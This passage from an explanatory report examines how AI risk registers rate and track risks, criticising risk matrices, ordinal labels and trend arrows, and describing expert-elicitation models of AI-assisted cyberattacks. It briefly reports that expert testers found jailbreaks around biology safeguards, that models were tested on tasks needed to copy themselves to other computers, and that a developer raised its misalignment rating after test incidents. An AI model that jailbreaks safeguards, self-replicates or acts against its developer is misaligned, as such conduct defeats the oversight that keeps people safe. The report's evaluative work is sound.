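Even this design misranks the earlier example, rating A yellow and B green although B is 2.7 times as large. The conditions guarantee the correct order only when one risk is red and the other is green. If likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, only about 12% of random pairs meet this requirement (2 × 1/9 × 5/9). *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

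The results are worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose a third risk, C, has a likelihood of 0.99 and a severity of 0.32. It is as large as B and is also green. A is the smallest of the three risks but the only one rated yellow. Flipping a coin to rank A against B would give the right answer half the time, whereas using the matrix would always give the wrong one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for cases like this. AI misuse partly fits this pattern, since fraud is frequent and usually limited, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and catastrophic.

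Cox adds that categories can't show where to spend money. If $1m of extra security would cut one "high" risk by $2m a year and another by $20m, the second is the better investment, but the two look the same on the matrix.

Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating, but other critics go further. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. Hubbard and Evans's *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) also criticises scoring. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Hubbard noted in an earlier book that many standards endorse these methods and that thousands of people hold certificates in them. The methods' popularity is therefore weak evidence that they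 work.

### How people read the labels

Even a well-designed scale can fail if its readers give the words different meanings. One matrix described by JPT uses "likely" for any probability above 40%. Many English speakers would take "likely" to mean more than 50%, and some much more. If one reader takes it to mean 40% and another 80%, the second expects twice as much harm from the same entry.

Cox points out that severity categories require subjective judgement when the consequences are uncertain, and that two people may give opposite ratings to the same risks. An attack that would usually cost $1m but could occasionally cost $1bn might be rated "medium" by an assessor who considers the usual case and "high" by one who considers the worst case. The rating alone doesn't show which case the assessor used.

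The layout of a matrix also affects how well people understand it. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research centre on risk communication, describes a study in which members of the public used matrices to decide which of two risks was worse according to the numbers. People who used one kind of matrix got 7 of 18 comparisons right. With the layout the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register, people got 11 right. Guessing would give 9 on average, so the first kind was apparently no help, and people using the better one still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

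A risk register can reduce confusion about words such as "likely" by printing a range next to each one, as in "likely (40% or more)". Two people reading the same row would then have the same range in mind, though the ranges don't turn an ordinal scale into a ratio scale.

### Levels that trigger an action

Most of these criticisms apply to ranking, averaging or multiplying risks. They have less force when a level only determines what somebody must do next. If a developer has to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, it needs to know whether the model has reached that level, but not whether that level is twice or ten times as dangerous as the one below.

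OpenAI uses its levels to decide what action to take, and it removed "low" and "medium" because no action depended on them. Having fewer levels also leaves fewer boundaries to argue about. The remaining levels are names for lists of requirements that differ by area. At High, OpenAI requires security controls in all three areas, safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and safeguards against misalignment in cybersecurity.

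A High rating in all three areas doesn't mean that a model is equally dangerous in each. OpenAI's framework ranks Critical above High within each area, but it doesn't rank High in biology against High in cybersecurity. Copying the three ratings into one column of a register implies a comparison that OpenAI hasn't made.

A trigger needs a boundary that people can apply. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the text they agreed to: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A practical test is whether two assessors with the same evidence would put the model on the same side of the threshold. METR's example tier, which sets a success rate on hacking challenges of a given length, would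 probably pass. OpenAI's criterion of "meaningful" help for novices is harder to apply, because one assessor might consider a 10% better chance of success meaningful and another might require a doubling.

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, make recommendations that would narrow this disagreement. They say developers should compare a model with a suitable base case to decide whether it adds "minimal" or "substantial" risk, estimate both the likelihood and the size of the harm, and decide which combinations are intolerable. They also say that people from outside the company should help set the thresholds, and that each threshold should include a margin of safety.

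The developer in an earlier example chose to act when a model would raise attackers' success rate to 5.5%. If the developer's tests can be off by one percentage point, a model measured at 5% may really be at 6%. Adding a one-point margin, so that the developer acts at a measured 4.5%, would catch that model but would also put unneeded controls on some models that are really below 5.5%. Raman and colleagues accept this kind of error and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that favour safety when data is limited.

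### Numbers without data

A numerical risk estimate can be as misleading as a label. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range rather than give a clear cutoff. The GovAI researchers had similar doubts about using risk estimates to make release decisions.

If experts think the yearly chance of a $100bn disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected yearly loss is between $10m and $1bn. A register that printed only "$100m" would leave out this hundredfold range, even though it would look more scientific than one that printed "high".

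*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* acknowledges that labels have practical advantages over numbers. They are simpler and more transparent and need less data, so policymakers may be more likely to use them in a crisis. The article still advises against relying mainly on labels to rank threats, because they can reverse the true order and cause problems when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others. This objection is about ranking and doesn't refute the use of a level as a trigger.

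Weather services issue warnings in levels. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes deriving each level from the forecast probability of a given severity, and a consistent way to evaluate the warnings. Forecasters can learn from the results because storms are common. An AI developer could check its levels for phishing or minor break-ins in much the same way, but it can't check its biology levels like this because that would mean waiting for several pandemics.

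A clear boundary can still be in the wrong place, for example when a developer bases a capability threshold on a poor risk estimate. Clear boundaries are also harder to find for harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination or job losses, which Raman and colleagues include among the risks that can become intolerable.

### Turning benchmark results into probabilities

SaferAI, which graded developers' frameworks, has been trying to supply the missing numbers. Its researchers ask experts how much an AI model with a given test score would help an attacker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that it would be better to calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities, but that expert judgement is needed as an intermediate step, as it is in the nuclear power industry.

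*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this to one step of a cyberattack. A criminal group has already tricked someone at a large American company with a targeted email and now has to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

The researchers chose five of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, experts estimated the attackers' chance of success if that task were the hardest one their AI model could reliably solve. The experts had 7.5 minutes to make an estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it in their group and 2.5 minutes to revise it.

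Experts estimated that the models available at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve even the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else about the attacks changed, losses would rise in proportion. A baseline loss of $12m a year would become $19.2m at 40% and $31.2m at 65%, so the model would add between $7.2m and $19.2m. With the cut-offs used earlier, the added loss would be rated either "medium" or "high".

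Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard challenges would help them a lot. Group B thought that hacking challenges are isolated puzzles, whereas making real malware means handling many connected problems at once. The final estimates for a task that took the fastest human team 42 minutes ranged from 35% to 45% in Group A and from 27% to 28% in Group B. More hacking challenges wouldn't resolve this, because the groups disagreed about what success on them shows. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real attacks, including studies of how much a model helps people.

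The pilot was quick, and seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question. The researchers removed data from two who had misunderstood what was asked. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after discussion.

The experts also assumed that the attackers could get full use of the model. The researchers treat the chance of getting that access as a separate probability, which they didn't ask the experts to estimate. An assessor could account for the developer's controls in that probability, then average over attackers with and without the model's help, as in the worked example. Unlike "high minus strong", that calculation has a definite answer, and anyone who doubts the controls can redo it with a different probability.

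### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack from start to finish in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate the yearly damage from each kind by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They estimate all four factors without AI, and again for attackers with unrestricted access to a model that performs at a given level on benchmarks. The difference in estimated yearly damage is the marginal risk before counting the developer's controls.

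An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here, s₁ to sₙ are successes at each step and B is the AI model's benchmark performance. Each probability assumes that the previous step worked. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the whole attack's success rate rises to about 59%. A register that rated each step would probably show "high" five times in both cases, which would hide the near doubling.

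The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had up to 50 estimates to make, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level for that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. A computer simulation drew thousands of random combinations from their ranges, using one expert's answers at a time to preserve the differences between experts.

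Asking people for every estimate in all nine models would have taken too long, so the researchers also used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. One human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values, but the totals may still be too low.

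In seven of the nine models, AI systems available in 2025 increased the estimated risk. Systems that could do every benchmark task would increase it considerably more. AI systems have since improved a lot, so the higher estimates are probably the better guide to the risk in 2026. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the models, so an assessor who looks only at attackers' success rate would miss part of the increase.

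Human experts disagreed most about quantities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The researchers tested whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's view. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some experts were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

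Modest disagreements become large ones when people multiply their estimates, as this invented example shows.

| Factor | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 80 |
| Attempts per group each year | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% |
| Damage from each success | $1.5m | $3m |
| Yearly loss | $7.2m | $86.4m |

The two experts differ by at most a factor of two on each row, but their totals differ by a factor of twelve. If they had only said "medium" and "high", nobody could have seen where they disagreed. With the table, they can look for data on how many groups there are or how much victims lose. Murray and colleagues give the ability to locate such disagreements as a main reason for publishing numbers. They also advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, which seems right given that the figures come from nine people and a set of simulated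 experts.

### Which uses need numbers

| What the assessor wants to do | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a model needs a fixed set of controls | A clear boundary |
| Put models in order on a single test | An order |
| Show how much the controls reduce a risk | Estimates before and after, in the same unit |
| Add up the risk from several models | Estimates in the same unit |
| Choose between two controls | The cost of each and the harm it prevents |
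| Compare a cyber risk with a biological one | Estimates in the same unit, with ranges |

Capability levels such as OpenAI's suit the first two rows. A residual rating belongs in the third row, so it needs at least a rough estimate of how much harm gets past the controls. Anyone who weighs benefits against harms, or checks whether twelve small increases add up to a large one, also needs numbers.

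A rough estimate is often enough. A loss after controls estimated at $0.1m to $0.6m is "low" anywhere in that range. An estimate of $0.5m to $6m should be recorded as "low to medium", and a cautious regulator would treat it as "medium". A control that costs $50,000 a year and prevents between $100,000 and $1m of harm is worth buying even at the low end of that range.

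## What a trend score measures

A trend score such as "rising" can be less precise than a level, because the assessor only has to know whether something went up or down. But registers seldom state what went up or down.

### Six things that can rise

| What is rising | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best models can do more |
| Access | More people can use a model with the ability |
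| Attempts | More people try to cause the harm, or each of them tries more often |
| Harm | Victims lose more |
| Weakness of controls | A larger share of misuse gets past the controls |
| Reporting | People record more of the incidents that happen |

Capability can rise while attempts and harm fall. In the worked example, criminals make 200 attempts a year and 5% succeed with an unprotected model, for a loss of $20m. Suppose a better model raises the success rate to 7%, but arrests cut the number of attempts to 120. There are then about 8.4 successes a year, and the loss falls to $16.8m.

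Access to AI capabilities can also grow even if the best models don't improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, cites outside data showing that open models had narrowed the gap with the best closed models to four to eight months. If the leading companies stopped improving their models for a year, open models could still catch up, giving more people the same abilities with fewer controls.

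Even within one table, "rising" can refer to different things. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses five areas of AI risk in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In its table, "rising" refers to a growing number of incidents for misuse and crime, the expanding reach of the harm for false information, and more high-risk deployments for critical systems. A reader therefore can't tell from these entries which of the three risks is growing fastest.

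### Better models behind better controls

Suppose the risk from a model's capabilities grows by 50% in a year, while the share of misuse that its controls miss falls from 10% to 4%. Applied to the worked example, the figures are:

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added loss without controls | $8m, "medium" | $12m, "high" | Up 50% |
| Share of misuse missed | 10% | 4% | Down 60% |
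| Added loss with controls | $0.8m, "low" | $0.48m, "low" | Down 40% |

An assessor would be right to write "high, rising" when leaving controls out, or "low, falling" when counting them. A single trend arrow can't show both, and writing "stable" as a compromise would be wrong about the risk both with and without controls.

Risk after controls is capability-driven risk multiplied by the share that the controls miss. Here, capability-driven risk grows to 1.5 times its earlier value and the share missed falls to 0.4 times its earlier value, so the remaining risk falls to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 times what it was. To keep the remaining risk constant when capability-driven risk grows by half, the developer has to cut the share missed by a third, from 10% to about 6.7%.

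The falling arrow doesn't show that the improvement may be temporary, or that a failure of the controls would now be more expensive. If the controls keep missing 4% while capability-driven risk keeps growing by 50% a year, the added loss will rise to $0.72m next year and $1.08m the year after, which is "medium". A thief who removed the controls could now cause $12m of added loss, up from $8m.

The direction of the trend can also be uncertain. Suppose the 4% comes from 200 independent test attacks, of which eight got through. At 95% confidence, the true share could be nearly 8%, which would mean an added loss of about $0.92m, more than last year's $0.8m. If 40 of 1,000 attacks got through, the upper limit would be about 5.4%, for an added loss of $0.65m. The fall would then be fairly clear, provided last year's figure was accurate.

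### What the UK's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its capability scores rose steeply.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified tasks that a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
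| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |

The length of the cyber tasks doubled roughly every eight months. The institute gives this figure as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

Some safeguards improved over the same period. The institute measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The experts still got past the safeguards of both models.

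A register would show rising danger if it tracked only the capability scores, and improving protection if it tracked only the seven-hour result. Neither measure gives a trend in residual risk, because expert hours don't show what share of real misuse gets through. A jailbreak that takes seven hours of expert work to develop might be out of reach for most novices acting alone, but that difficulty offers much less protection once somebody publishes the jailbreak.

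Two models are also weak evidence of a trend in controls. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent models, and that safeguards were often weaker for requests outside biology. It also found less progress on open models. An assessor could therefore report rapid improvement or almost none, depending on which models and kinds of misuse they chose.

The institute found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it is protected. It compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). An assessor therefore can't reliably estimate the trend in protection from the trend in capability, or the reverse.

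Most of the institute's charts of progress plot the best result so far, so their lines can never fall. If four successive models score 40, 60, 45 and 50, the line runs 40, 60, 60, 60. This is a sensible way to show what the most capable available model can do, since an attacker may choose that one, but it is a poor way to show whether new models are getting safer.

Better testing can raise a capability score too. The institute raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving only the scaffolding around it. Attackers can also improve their scaffolding, so the higher score may be the better estimate of the danger, but an assessor shouldn't attribute the whole increase to progress between models.

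### Revised scales and full scales

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, a 20% cut cancels about two and a half months of growth. That hardly affects a trend over several years, but it matters a lot when comparing two models released a few months apart.

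Suppose a register lists a horizon of 10 hours for a model before the correction and 9 hours for its successor afterwards. If the corrected value for the first model is 8 hours, the horizon has risen by 12.5%, even though the listed values show a fall. The assessor has to recalculate the old value or mark a break in the series.

The same applies to thresholds described in words. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists changed thresholds, and a model can fall on the other side of a threshold because the company changed it. To tell whether the model or the threshold caused the different result, an assessor would have to judge the old model by the new threshold, or the new model by the old one.

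A scale also doesn't show increases within its top level. With the cut-offs used here, a yearly loss that grows from $12m to $500m stays "high". Adding an arrow ("high, rising") shows that the loss has grown, but not whether it grew by a tenth or fortyfold. OpenAI's Critical level has the same limitation, since a much more capable successor to GPT-6 Astra would also be Critical.

Tests can reach their limit in this way too. The World Internet Conference repeats METR's caution that time horizons beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain, so a flat line above that point may mean only that the test can't measure further progress. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, a model that already scores 92 can gain at most eight more points, so its score has to rise more slowly even if its ability to attack real systems keeps growing quickly.

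### Counting incidents

An incident count seems to measure harm more directly than a test score does. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. According to the World Internet Conference, the monitor held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average therefore rose by at least half, from about 383 in 2025 to 575 or more in 2026.

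But the monitor's count could have risen from 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025 without any increase in harm. This would happen if there were 10,000 incidents each year and the media reported 27% of them in 2024 and 46% in 2025. The monitor also counts hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. It uses software to group reports into incidents, so a change in that software could alter the total.

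The World Internet Conference warns in a footnote that growth in records isn't the same as growth in actual incidents, yet its summary table lists rising incident numbers as part of the severity of misuse. The footnote is right, and even an accurate count of incidents wouldn't measure severity, because a thousand attempted phone scams can do less damage than one successful attack on a hospital.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remains limited for the vast majority of risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). A yearly survey asking similar companies the same questions about their losses would depend less on press attention, though companies might still fail to notice that an attacker had used AI.

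Registers of tools can have the same weakness. RAND plans to add automated web searches to its successor to the Global Risk Index, so that it can detect new biological tools in near real time. This should make the register more complete, but if the number of "Red" tools then rises from 13 to 20, some of the seven extra tools may be old ones that the researchers had missed. Recording each tool's release date and discovery date would help to show which tools are new.

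### From "very low" to "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in July 2026 and that of Opus 5.5 as "low" in September. Taken at face value, these labels mean that the newer model is more likely to act against its developer's intentions.

But Anthropic raised its misalignment rating over the summer because it was more uncertain after the test incidents, which involved earlier models. The label for Opus 5.5 may also have changed because Anthropic became less sure of its assessment.

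Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise a risk label. Suppose a company thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is most likely 1 in 100,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 20,000. After an unexpected incident, it keeps the same best guess but can no longer rule out 1 in 2,000. If the company is cautious and bases its label on the upper limit, it should raise the label.

The two labels therefore support the conclusion that Anthropic was less confident about alignment risk in September than in July. They don't establish that Opus 5.5 is worse aligned than Opus 5. To establish that, Anthropic would have to judge both models on the same date, with the same tests and the same knowledge of the incidents. Opus 5 might then get "low" as well, which would mean that the July label was too optimistic and there was no difference between the models to report.

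### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform that combines a model's capability and controls into one number, called a risk index. The platform gives each model this index, a capability score and a safety score in four areas (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control). *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports results for the third quarter of 2025, covering models from 15 developers. Over a year, the index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

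Those figures are the highest index any model had reached so far, so they could not fall. Results for individual model families varied more. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices. Indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in three of the four areas, while Grok's rose sharply in loss of control. "Frontier risks have risen" is a fair summary of the worst case but the wrong trend to enter for DeepSeek.

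Concordia AI's index takes safety into account as well as capability, so the low index for GPT models is consistent with OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-5 in biology.

How an index combines its capability and safety scores can determine whether the trend rises or falls. Suppose a developer's new model scores higher on both, each out of 100. One rule multiplies the capability score by the fraction of safety points the model missed. Another averages the capability score and the number of safety points missed. The two rules can give opposite trends for the same scores. Both are invented for illustration, and neither is Concordia AI's formula.

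| | Capability | Safety | Index by multiplying | Index by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 60 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | (40 + 40) / 2 = 40 |
| New model | 80 | 90 | 80 × 0.1 = 8 | (80 + 10) / 2 = 45 |

The first index falls by half and the second rises by an eighth, although both use the same test results. Multiplying is closer to how controls work in the earlier examples, since perfect controls would bring the index to zero. Under averaging, a capable model with a perfect safety score would still look fairly risky. But even multiplying treats a safety score of 90 as if the controls stopped 90% of harm, which refusal and honesty tests can't establish.

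Percentage changes also make sense only if the index is a ratio scale. A rise from 20 to 26 points is 30%, but if the designer had added 20 points to every score, the same rise would be from 40 to 46, or 15%. For the same reason, a 50% rise in the loss-of-control index doesn't show that loss-of-control risk grew about three times as fast as chemical risk.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) makes some of these choices visible. It gives nine AI developers overall letter grades from B+ to F+, and lets users adjust the weight of capability and choose between worst-case and average scores. This is better than a fixed formula that nobody can inspect, but anyone quoting a grade needs to include the settings and keep them the same when comparing dates.

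Concordia AI's separate capability and safety scores are more informative than its index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety, so a higher index for them comes mainly from capability. The safety scores also show weak controls in one biology test, where only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts. A developer can act on either finding, but can't tell from a 38% rise in the biology index whether the problem is new abilities or poor refusals.

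Controls can also move in different directions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a May 2026 report that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The increase could be real, given how quickly models improved in 2026, but it could also come from the change in version. Readers would need to know that the older models were scored again under version 2.0 before treating the increase as growth in risk.

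### A trend that readers can interpret

To interpret a trend, readers need to know what was measured, the results of the same test on at least two stated dates, and the uncertainty in each result. They also need capability and controls reported separately. Here is an invented entry for a flaw-finding model and its successor.

| Quantity | March 2026 | September 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the same 100 hacking tasks, safeguards off | 40% (30% to 50%) | 65% (55% to 74%) | Rising |
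| Share of 1,000 test attacks that got past the controls | 10% (8% to 12%) | 4% (3% to 5%) | Falling |
| Reported break-ins that involved the model | 3 | 5 | Unclear |

The last row is marked "unclear" because a change from three to five could easily be chance, and investigators may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. The second row needs a note if the testers changed their methods. Reusing the same attacks makes the two dates comparable, but a developer can train its model to resist those particular attacks. Testers would do best to run the old attacks for comparison and a new set to test the controls against current methods, and then report the results separately.

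The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* tracks the probability of specific kinds of catastrophe. Several AI models research these risks every week, and each gives a probability with a short explanation and its main sources. They also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A reader can therefore see which risk is supposed to have risen, when and why.

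The forecasts are judgements, and nobody can check the probability of a rare catastrophe against a long record of such events. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the best AI models are nearly as accurate on its ForecastBench test as superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. This result is weaker evidence of the models' accuracy on catastrophes than on frequent events. The trend could also jump when a new model joins the group of forecasters. Running the old and new groups side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the jump came from the new model.

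Many assessors won't have enough data to identify a trend for every row of the register. If a developer has tested its controls only once, the assessor should record the trend in those controls as "unknown", even if the trend in capability is obvious.
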